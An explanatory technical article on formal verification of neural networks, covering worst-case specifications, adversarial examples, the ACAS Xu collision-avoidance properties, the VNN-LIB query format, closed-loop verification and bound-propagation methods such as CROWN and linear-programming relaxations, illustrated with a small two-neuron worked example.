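# Formal verification of neural networks: worst-case guarantees, their cost and restrictions, and the alternatives

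## What it means to prove a worst-case claim about a neural network

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The requirement might be that a controller's commands stay within safe limits for all sensor readings in its operating range, or that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel's value changes slightly. Researchers call such a requirement a specification, which consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The set usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test, so a proof has to cover them all at once. The proof gives a worst-case bound, a number that the output (or the error) cannot exceed for any input in the set.

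Neural network verification combines machine learning with formal methods, the older discipline of proving that software and hardware do what their designers intended. Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

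### Layers, weights and activation functions

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, passes numbers through a series of layers and never loops back. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to the sum. In the matrix notation that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) use in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

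z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

Here z_0 is the input x, the matrix W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases and σ is the activation function, which the last layer often omits. Chaining the layers gives a single function f from inputs to outputs. Training sets the weights and biases. Once it stops, f is a fixed formula, and one can in principle prove things about it as about any other formula.

Without σ the proofs would be easy. A chain of weighted sums collapses into one weighted sum, and over a box of inputs its largest value sits at a corner that anyone can read off from the signs of the weights. The difficulty comes from the activation functions, of which these are the most familiar:

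| Input z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU: max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| tanh: (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z) | −0.999 | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^−z) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line without limit. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped curves that are steepest at zero. Tanh levels off toward −1 and 1, and sigmoid levels off toward 0 and 1. ReLU's straight pieces make it easier to reason about, and much early work on verification relied on them. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) aimed to extend the methods to curved functions.

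### Why a good test score does not bound the worst input

Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. If future inputs come from the same source as the test set, this accuracy is a fair estimate of how often the network will be right. But because accuracy is an average, a region of inputs that almost never turns up barely affects it, however badly the network behaves there.

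In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it misread about 2% of the test images. For each test image, they then used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the network's answer. The search succeeded every time, raising the error rate to 100% with an average change of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of nearly the same size produced an error rate of only 2.2%, so tests on clean and noisy images would have missed the problem. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples and described them as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits.

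A chosen change to an input can do much more damage than a random one of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why, using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input can move by at most ε, the worst change moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so the effects add up and the score shifts by εmn. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equal in size, the typical shift is only εm√n. For a digit image of 784 pixels, the chosen change therefore shifts the score 28 times as much as the random one. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in this way, the error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

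In a linear model that shift is exactly the worst one possible, but in a deep network the same method gives only a good guess. If an attack, meaning a search for adversarial examples, succeeds, it proves that the network is not robust. If it fails, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained 26 networks containing 206 planted adversarial examples, all within the permitted change, that strong attacks did not find.

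A decade of defenses has reduced the problem but not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly but only 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255. Even the lower figure is an optimistic measure of worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could reduce it further. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) gives the ordering certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack, where certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the answer.

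### The verification problem

Write X for the set of allowed inputs and Y for the set of acceptable outputs. The verification problem, as Liu and colleagues state it, is to decide whether

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

If the claim is that a classifier is robust at an image x0, X contains every image within a distance ε (the perturbation radius) of x0, and Y contains every output in which the correct label has the highest score.

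An equivalent form is often more useful. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treat verification as an optimization problem. Suppose the condition on the outputs is a linear inequality, c·f(x) + d ≤ 0. Then define the largest violation

v* = the maximum of c·f(x) + d over all x in X.

The property holds exactly when v* ≤ 0. If Y involves several inequalities, each requires its own maximization. Proving the property doesn't require computing v* exactly, because an upper bound on v* that is zero or less is enough. A single input whose violation is above zero refutes the property. Most verification methods compute good upper bounds with little computation, or split the problem up when the bounds are too loose.

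A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Take as a running example

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1,

and the claim that y ≤ 2.5. The two neurons are the first layer of a slightly larger network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) work through in *When to Trust AI*. Here X is a square, Y is everything up to 2.5, and the violation is y − 2.5.

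Each ReLU outputs either zero or its own input, so there are four cases:

- If both sums are at least zero, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only x1 + x2 is positive, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only x1 − x2 is positive, y = x1 − x2, which is also at most 2.
- If neither is positive, y = 0.

The point (1, 0) gives y = 1 + 1 = 2, as does every other point on the edge x1 = 1. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the claim holds because the largest violation, −0.5, is negative.

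Now suppose somebody tries to establish the claim by sampling. The average output over the square is 2/3, which tells them nothing about the maximum. The largest value among a thousand random points is better evidence: it will typically land within a hundredth of 2 and will never go above it. That pattern suggests the claim is true, and here it is. But add one more neuron, so that the output becomes y + 1000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.998). The new network agrees with the old one everywhere except in a sliver at the corner (1, 1), where its output climbs to 4. A million random points have about three chances in four of missing every violation. In that event the samples from the two networks would look just the same, and the claim is true of one network and false of the other. (Random samples can support a weaker statement, that violations are rare, and the statistical guarantees start from there.)

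The same thing happens outside toy examples. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes networks that compute on encrypted data. These networks have to replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it only over a limited range. If a designer picks that range from samples, it may be too narrow, and a legitimate input can then push a value outside it, overflow the computation and leave a result that the user cannot decrypt. Manino avoids this by first computing guaranteed bounds on the range and then fitting the polynomial to them.

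### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It may report that the property holds, produce a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or stop without an answer because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time.

The running example can produce all three outcomes. The case analysis above proves y ≤ 2.5. If the claim were y ≤ 1.9, the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately would compute a maximum of 2 for each, giving y ≤ 4. That bound is correct but too weak to decide whether y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier would have to return "unknown".

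An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick test for a verdict of "proved", so the user has to trust the method and the code behind it. The competition's rules reflect this difference. Ladner and colleagues gave a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to support its claim, since it could settle the dispute by producing the input.

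A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and a complete verifier that reaches its time limit still returns "unknown".

Papers define soundness differently. For Liu and colleagues, it concerns only the verdict "holds", so a sound but incomplete method may report a violation that does not exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Readers need to know which meaning applies to interpret a tool's claims. Under either definition, soundness is usually proved for an algorithm that uses exact numbers, while the tool that implements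 it may have bugs and the network runs in rounded arithmetic.

Even a flawless proof covers only what the specification states. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct. If a classifier confidently mislabels an image, a certificate guarantees that it will give every nearby image the same wrong label.

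### Adjustable guarantees

If verification of a trained network returns "unknown" or a counterexample, the user can settle for a weaker claim, use more computing time or train another network, which may also fail. This is why many people would prefer an adjustable guarantee, with a parameter that the user sets to trade the strength of the guarantee against accuracy or computing time. One such parameter is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In the networks of Chiron and colleagues, a correct prediction provably stays correct under any change to the input up to a radius of M/(√2·L), where M is the margin between the top score and the runner-up. At a fixed margin, halving L doubles the radius. But a network with a small L has trouble producing large margins and fitting the data, so lowering L favors robustness over accuracy. *Expressive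 Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) instead trains on a mixture with weight α on a provable bound on the error and 1 − α on the error under attack, and statistical methods let the user choose a confidence level. Computing time can also be the parameter. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues gives a valid bound whenever the user stops it, and further computation can tighten that bound. The right setting depends on the application. Bunzel remarks that losing 2 points of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for protection against attacks, while losing 10 may make a model unusable.

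## Writing the property to be verified

Someone has to write the specification before a verifier can run. Most properties in use constrain the inputs and the outputs separately. Others compare two runs of the network or relate an output to its own input, and these have been awkward to express.

### The kinds of property in use

Local robustness, the property that adversarial examples violate, is the most common. If a classifier assigns label c to an input x0 and f_j is its score for label j, the formula is

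f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j, whenever |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every i.

The permitted inputs fill a box with sides of length 2ε around x0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early complete verifier for ReLU networks and tested this property on an aircraft network at five points. Three of the points were robust at every radius ε up to 0.1, while the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Wider boxes also took longer to verify. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

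An input-output safety rule covers a region that the user chooses, with no example at its center:

if a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every i, then C·f(x) ≤ d,

where C·f(x) ≤ d stands for a list of linear inequalities on the outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace in which a network estimates how much working life an aircraft component has left. Its rules require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the sensor readings lie in certain ranges.

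Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output:

if x_k ≤ x′_k and x_i = x′_i for every other i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotone in x1 because raising x1 cannot lower either term. It is not monotone in x2, because when x1 = 0, the output falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0. Database designers need monotonicity from networks that predict how many records a query will return.

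Monotonicity and global robustness are both hyperproperties because they compare two runs of the network. Taken literally, global robustness would require any two nearby inputs to get the same label. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Katz and colleagues instead limited how much each score may change when the input changes by at most ε. They encoded two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only on small networks. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) proposes attaching two helper networks, one that generates the pairs of inputs and one that checks the outputs, so that existing verifiers can check the combined network.

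A bounded prediction error compares the network with a reference function g:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for all x in X.

For networks that predict where a record sits in a database, the competition's benchmark divides the inputs into intervals and specifies a range of acceptable outputs for each. Another benchmark requires the output of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft to stay within a band around a linear model, Ax + b.

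Lyapunov stability concerns a controlled system, in which the network's output changes the next input. Let the state follow x_{t+1} = g(x_t, f(x_t)), where f is the controller and g describes the physics. The designer supplies a function V, comparable to energy, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The property is

V(g(x, f(x))) < V(x) for every x with V(x) ≤ c, except the target itself.

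If that region is bounded and the functions are continuous, every path that starts in the region stays there and settles at the target. A verifier can therefore prove a claim about unlimited time by checking a condition on a single step. The 2026 benchmark for this property replaces the physics of a small drone with a ReLU network trained to approximate it, so a proof applies only to the approximation.

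### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The field's best-known specifications come from ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

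Every network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) ρ, the angle to it θ, its relative heading ψ, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong turn to the left, and a weak or strong turn to the right, and the lowest score wins. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs, and wrote ten properties. Property 3 reads:

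if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. In words, if the intruder is almost straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, the network must not report that all is clear. The rule covers only a narrow set of cases, in which the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second and so would meet within a second. It doesn't constrain what the network outputs ten seconds earlier, when a turn would do more good.

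| Property | Required behavior | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | Held on 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear" never has the worst score | Failed on 35 of 36 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Held on all 42 tested |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | Held on all 42 tested |
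| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or weak left | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | Held |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but there the specification was at fault. The researchers decided that the behavior was acceptable because the networks lean toward repeating their previous advisory.

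The choice of networks matters too. Katz and colleagues didn't test property 3 on three networks, which cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of the three violate the property. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory. The competition nevertheless checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. So a correct "violated" verdict in the competition doesn't by itself show that a network is dangerous.

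### Encoding the search for a counterexample

A verifier normally takes the negation of the property as its query and searches for an input that satisfies it, which would be a counterexample. For the claim y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, the query asks for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 with y > 2.5. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means no such input exists, so the property holds. "Sat" means the tool found a counterexample. A user who writes y ≤ 2.5 into the query by mistake will get "sat", since (0, 0) satisfies it, and may wrongly conclude that the property fails.

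Negation also swaps "and" with "or". Robustness requires the correct label to beat every other label, so an input is a counterexample if any other label ties with or beats the correct one, and the query joins these comparisons with "or". Property 3 requires at least one of the other four advisories to score lower than "clear of conflict", so its query requires "clear of conflict" to score no higher than each of the four, with the comparisons joined by "and".

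The same trick can show that something is possible. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooling-tower controller whose engineers wanted to know whether it could select a fan speed in a certain range. They specified that the speed always stays outside that range, so a counterexample is an input that produces a speed inside it.

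Most tools read the query in VNN-LIB, a shared text format, and the network in ONNX, a common format for trained models. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB supported only one network, with one input array and one output array. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who needed two copies of a network had to merge them into a new file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar, and different tools accepted incompatible dialects.

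In version 2.0 a query can declare several networks. After a line that gives the version, the monotonicity of the running example in x1 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (>= A[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= A[1] -1.0))
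(assert (<= A[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The last line describes a pair in which the output falls although x1 does not, and the correct answer is "unsat". The "equal-to" line lets a tool reuse the bounds it computes for one copy on the other. A similar keyword covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also allows several inputs and outputs per network, conditions on values inside the network, and explicit number types. The type "real" lets the tool reason in exact arithmetic, even though the deployed network rounds its numbers.

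The language still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines in a benchmark on power-grid constraints had to be built into the network itself. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track was available in version 2.0, and tools used version 1.0 when they couldn't handle a construct.

### Where a proved property falls short of safety

Local proofs do not cover inputs that lie outside all of their boxes. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, considers this the main weakness of robustness verification, which relies on a finite set of examples. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such boxes were too small to cover inputs from the test set. A user can verify each new input as it arrives, but this requires running the verifier every time. Certified accuracy estimates how often this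 verification would succeed. Geng and colleagues propose defining the input set by a pattern of active and inactive neurons instead of by distance from an example, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) develops this idea. Such a set can extend further than a box, but it is hard for a person to tell which inputs belong to it.

Boxes of pixel values also poorly represent many ordinary changes. Turning a handwritten digit by a few degrees flips pixels along its edges from black to white, a change of about 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a common radius for color images is 8/255. Fog or low sun can change the whole picture. Widening the box to cover such changes doesn't help, because a box of radius 1 contains every possible image. The output condition can be just as crude, because robustness treats all wrong labels alike. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural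 Networks* (2019) argues that the true requirement often depends on what the labels mean.

One remedy is to put a generative model in front of the network. This model turns a few numbers into an image, so a small box around those numbers covers a family of realistic images. Fijalkow proposed this as a route to global robustness, and several benchmarks in the 2026 competition use it. In one, the generator produces a road scene from a chosen distance to the car ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings, and the verifier checks that the network being verified estimates the distance correctly. Another benchmark generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they don't cover fog if the generator never learned to produce it.

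Modeling the camera directly avoids that dependence, but so far only for tiny movements. A benchmark on indoor robots computes how each pixel varies as the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimeter.

### From the network to the aircraft

Even a perfect specification of the network's outputs does not describe how the aircraft moves. Whether a "strong right" advisory prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft turns and on the advisories that follow. Katz and colleagues left that analysis to future work. Closed-loop verification attempts it by combining the network with a model of the physics. Most closed-loop tools start from a set of initial states, compute a set that encloses every state the system can reach after each control step, and check that these sets avoid the unsafe region.

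Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results from a yearly competition for such tools, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One involves VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The intruder starts about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending toward it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The full specification allows the pilot several accelerations in response to most advisories. Since some tools cannot follow every choice, the organizers let them fix one per step, either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, ran both versions and agreed on every verdict:

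| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the verification result depends entirely on an assumption about the pilot. In a pendulum benchmark, the result depended on how often the controller was assumed to update its command. Three tools verified the controller with updates every 0.05 seconds, but a fourth, which assumed continuous updates, found a violation.

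Closed-loop analysis works only on a much smaller scale than analysis of networks alone. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons, and the longest specification covered 40 seconds. That specification, for a docking spacecraft whose speed limit depends on its distance, remained unsolved for another year.

A time limit weakens a safety guarantee, since the safety of a car's cruise control shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) remove the limit by starting with a set of control actions that earlier researchers had proved safe for unlimited time. They convert this set into an input-output rule and verify that the network always satisfies it, which proves that the modeled aircraft is safe for unlimited time too. They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with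 270 ReLUs and intruders in level flight, excluding "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks were safe after two of the eight remaining previous advisories ("do not climb" and "do not descend") and unsafe after the other six. In one counterexample, the network issues an instruction to descend after an instruction to climb, causing a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

### Questions for a reviewer

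- Which hazard does the property address, and who translated it? Fink and colleagues describe a chain in which a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete and a formal-methods expert encodes it. These people use different vocabularies, and the translation usually takes several rounds.
- How many of the inputs recorded in real operation fall inside X? A reviewer can count them.
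- Does X contain anything at all? If two input limits contradict each other, no counterexample can exist and the tool will report a proof. Deleting the output condition and running the query again exposes the error, because the answer should then be "sat".
- Can the query fail? Tightening the limit until a violation must exist, as with y ≤ 1.9 in the running example, tests whether the author negated the property correctly.
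- Are the units and scaling right? Sasaki and colleagues list an advisory to climb at 1500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. Teuber and colleagues give such rates in feet per minute.
- Is the verified file the deployed one, including any rescaling of inputs before the network and any processing of its outputs?
- What does the proof assume about the physics, the timing of commands, the people involved and the length of operation?
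- What will the developers do if the property fails? They should decide before running the tool, because after a failure it is tempting to declare the behavior acceptable.

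## Computing bounds on a network's outputs

Most verifiers bound the largest violation of a property by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses all of the network's possible outputs. Any bound on the relaxation therefore also holds for the network. Tighter relaxations take longer to compute, but they can prove true properties that looser ones leave unproved.

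### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the ranges of a layer as a vector of centers μ and a vector of radii r. A linear step with weights W and bias b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

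where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease, so applying them to the two ends of a range gives the new range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both inputs have center 0 and radius 1. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each have center 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each range into [0, 2], and adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 4], which is too wide to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

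Each neuron's range is exact here, and the error appears only when the method adds the ranges. The first neuron reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but the ranges don't capture that both neurons depend on x2. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the widened ranges become inputs to the next layer.

Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by merging the output condition with the last layer. Suppose two scores are 2h and h, with h between 0 and 2. Bounding them separately gives [0, 4] and [0, 2], which only guarantees that their difference is at least −2. Bounding the difference 2h − h = h directly shows that it is at least 0. Interval bounds are still usually weak on a network trained without them. They are mainly used during training, which can adjust the network until the bounds become tight.

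### Bounding each ReLU with two lines

Linear functions of the inputs make better bounds than constants because they preserve how different neurons depend on the same inputs. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation (the weighted sum that enters its activation function), and suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and a straight line describes it exactly.

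If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The graph of ReLU bends upward at zero, so it never rises above the line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). This gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a lower bound, any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ az.

The lower line az holds for positive z because az ≤ z, and for negative z because az ≤ 0. The upper line is farthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). For a neuron with range [−2, 2] the gap is 1, and for [−1, 1] it is 1/2.

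CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, combines these lines by working backward from the output. DeepPoly does much the same. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure in steps. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons:

1. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. Use the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
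2. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Set each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom.

In the running example both coefficients are 1, and with l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is z/2 + 1. So

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

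The x2 terms cancel, which is why the bound is 3 and not 4. It still doesn't prove that y ≤ 2.5.

The method does much better on small input sets. If x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, both neurons are stable, and backward substitution gives y = 2·x1, with the exact range [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range [0.6, 1.4].

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN has to bound every neuron in the earlier layers before it can bound the output. That takes roughly one backward pass per neuron, and the total time for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³. Even so, the CROWN paper reports a run time of about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN proved robustness up to an average radius of 0.00169. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, reached 0.00134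 in a little over half the time.

The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which makes it possible to prove to an outsider that a bound is correct. Zhong and colleagues built a cryptographic proof system that lets a model's owner do this for a CROWN bound without revealing the weights. For networks with more than 2.9 million parameters, creating a proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds.

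### Choosing the slopes

The slope a of the lower line is a free choice. CROWN sets it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and ReLU. But the line with the smallest area isn't always the one that gives the best bound on the output. Consider the lower bound on y in the running example. CROWN's rule picks a = 1 for both neurons, so

y ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≥ −2.

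Slopes of 0 would give y ≥ 0, which is exact, and even plain intervals find that bound.

α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as parameters and improves them by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. With slopes a1 and a2 for the two neurons, the lower bound works out as −2 times the larger slope, so the optimizer pushes both toward 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, which means the user can stop at any point. Each step costs another calculation of the bound plus its gradient.

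α-CROWN does not help prove the claim y ≤ 2.5. The upper bound on y uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope, so it stays at 3. In deeper networks the coefficients usually have mixed signs, so the slopes affect both upper and lower bounds.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools work forward instead, computing a set that contains all the values a layer can take. One such set is the zonotope, which expresses each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Neurons share these terms, so the set represents how their values vary together.

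In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. For an unstable ReLU, the zonotope uses a band between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, and adds a fresh noise term for the position within the band. The first neuron becomes (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2 and the second becomes (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2. Their sum is

y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. As Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, the parallel lines are what separates zonotopes and Fast-Lin from CROWN and DeepPoly, where the two slopes can differ.

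A star set also consists of a center and weighted directions, but its weights can be restricted by any list of linear inequalities. For an unstable neuron with output h, it can include h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line together. This encloses the neuron more tightly than a band does, and bounds y between 0 and 3. However, computing a bound now requires solving an optimization problem. Star-set tools can also split a neuron into its two cases, which keeps the representation exact but multiplies the number of sets.

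### Linear programs and the convex relaxation barrier

The inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains ReLU's graph between l and u. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Maximizing the output subject to the triangle for each unstable neuron and the linear equations for each layer is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly. CROWN uses only one lower line for each neuron, while the linear program uses both, so the linear program's bound is at least as good.

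In the running example, it again gives a maximum of 3. At the input (1, 0), both neurons actually output 1, but the triangles allow each to output 1.5.

Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years measuring how much verifiers would gain from solving the linear program exactly, for the range of every neuron as well as for the output. The table gives some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the share of test images misclassified after a permitted change, which is a lower limit on the share that are unsafe. The other columns give the share that each method could not prove safe, though the exact search also raised the lower limit.

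| Training | Radius | Attack | Exact search | Best linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact search was limited to an hour per image and didn't always finish, so two of its entries are ranges. With ordinary training, the best linear program failed to certify 26.41% of the images, but at most 13.48% were vulnerable or misclassified, so about half of its failures came from the relaxation rather than the network. Salman and colleagues also found that, on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the largest radius that any of the linear methods could prove was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded.

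They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately over its own range, including CROWN, α-CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes. They also proved that the method of Dvijotham and colleagues, which penalizes violations of the network's equations and optimizes the penalty weights, converges to the same value. Better optimization can therefore bring a verifier up to the barrier but not past it. The barrier's effect depends on the network. In the last row of the table, where training had already made the linear bounds tight, it accounts for a gap of less than 3 percentage points.

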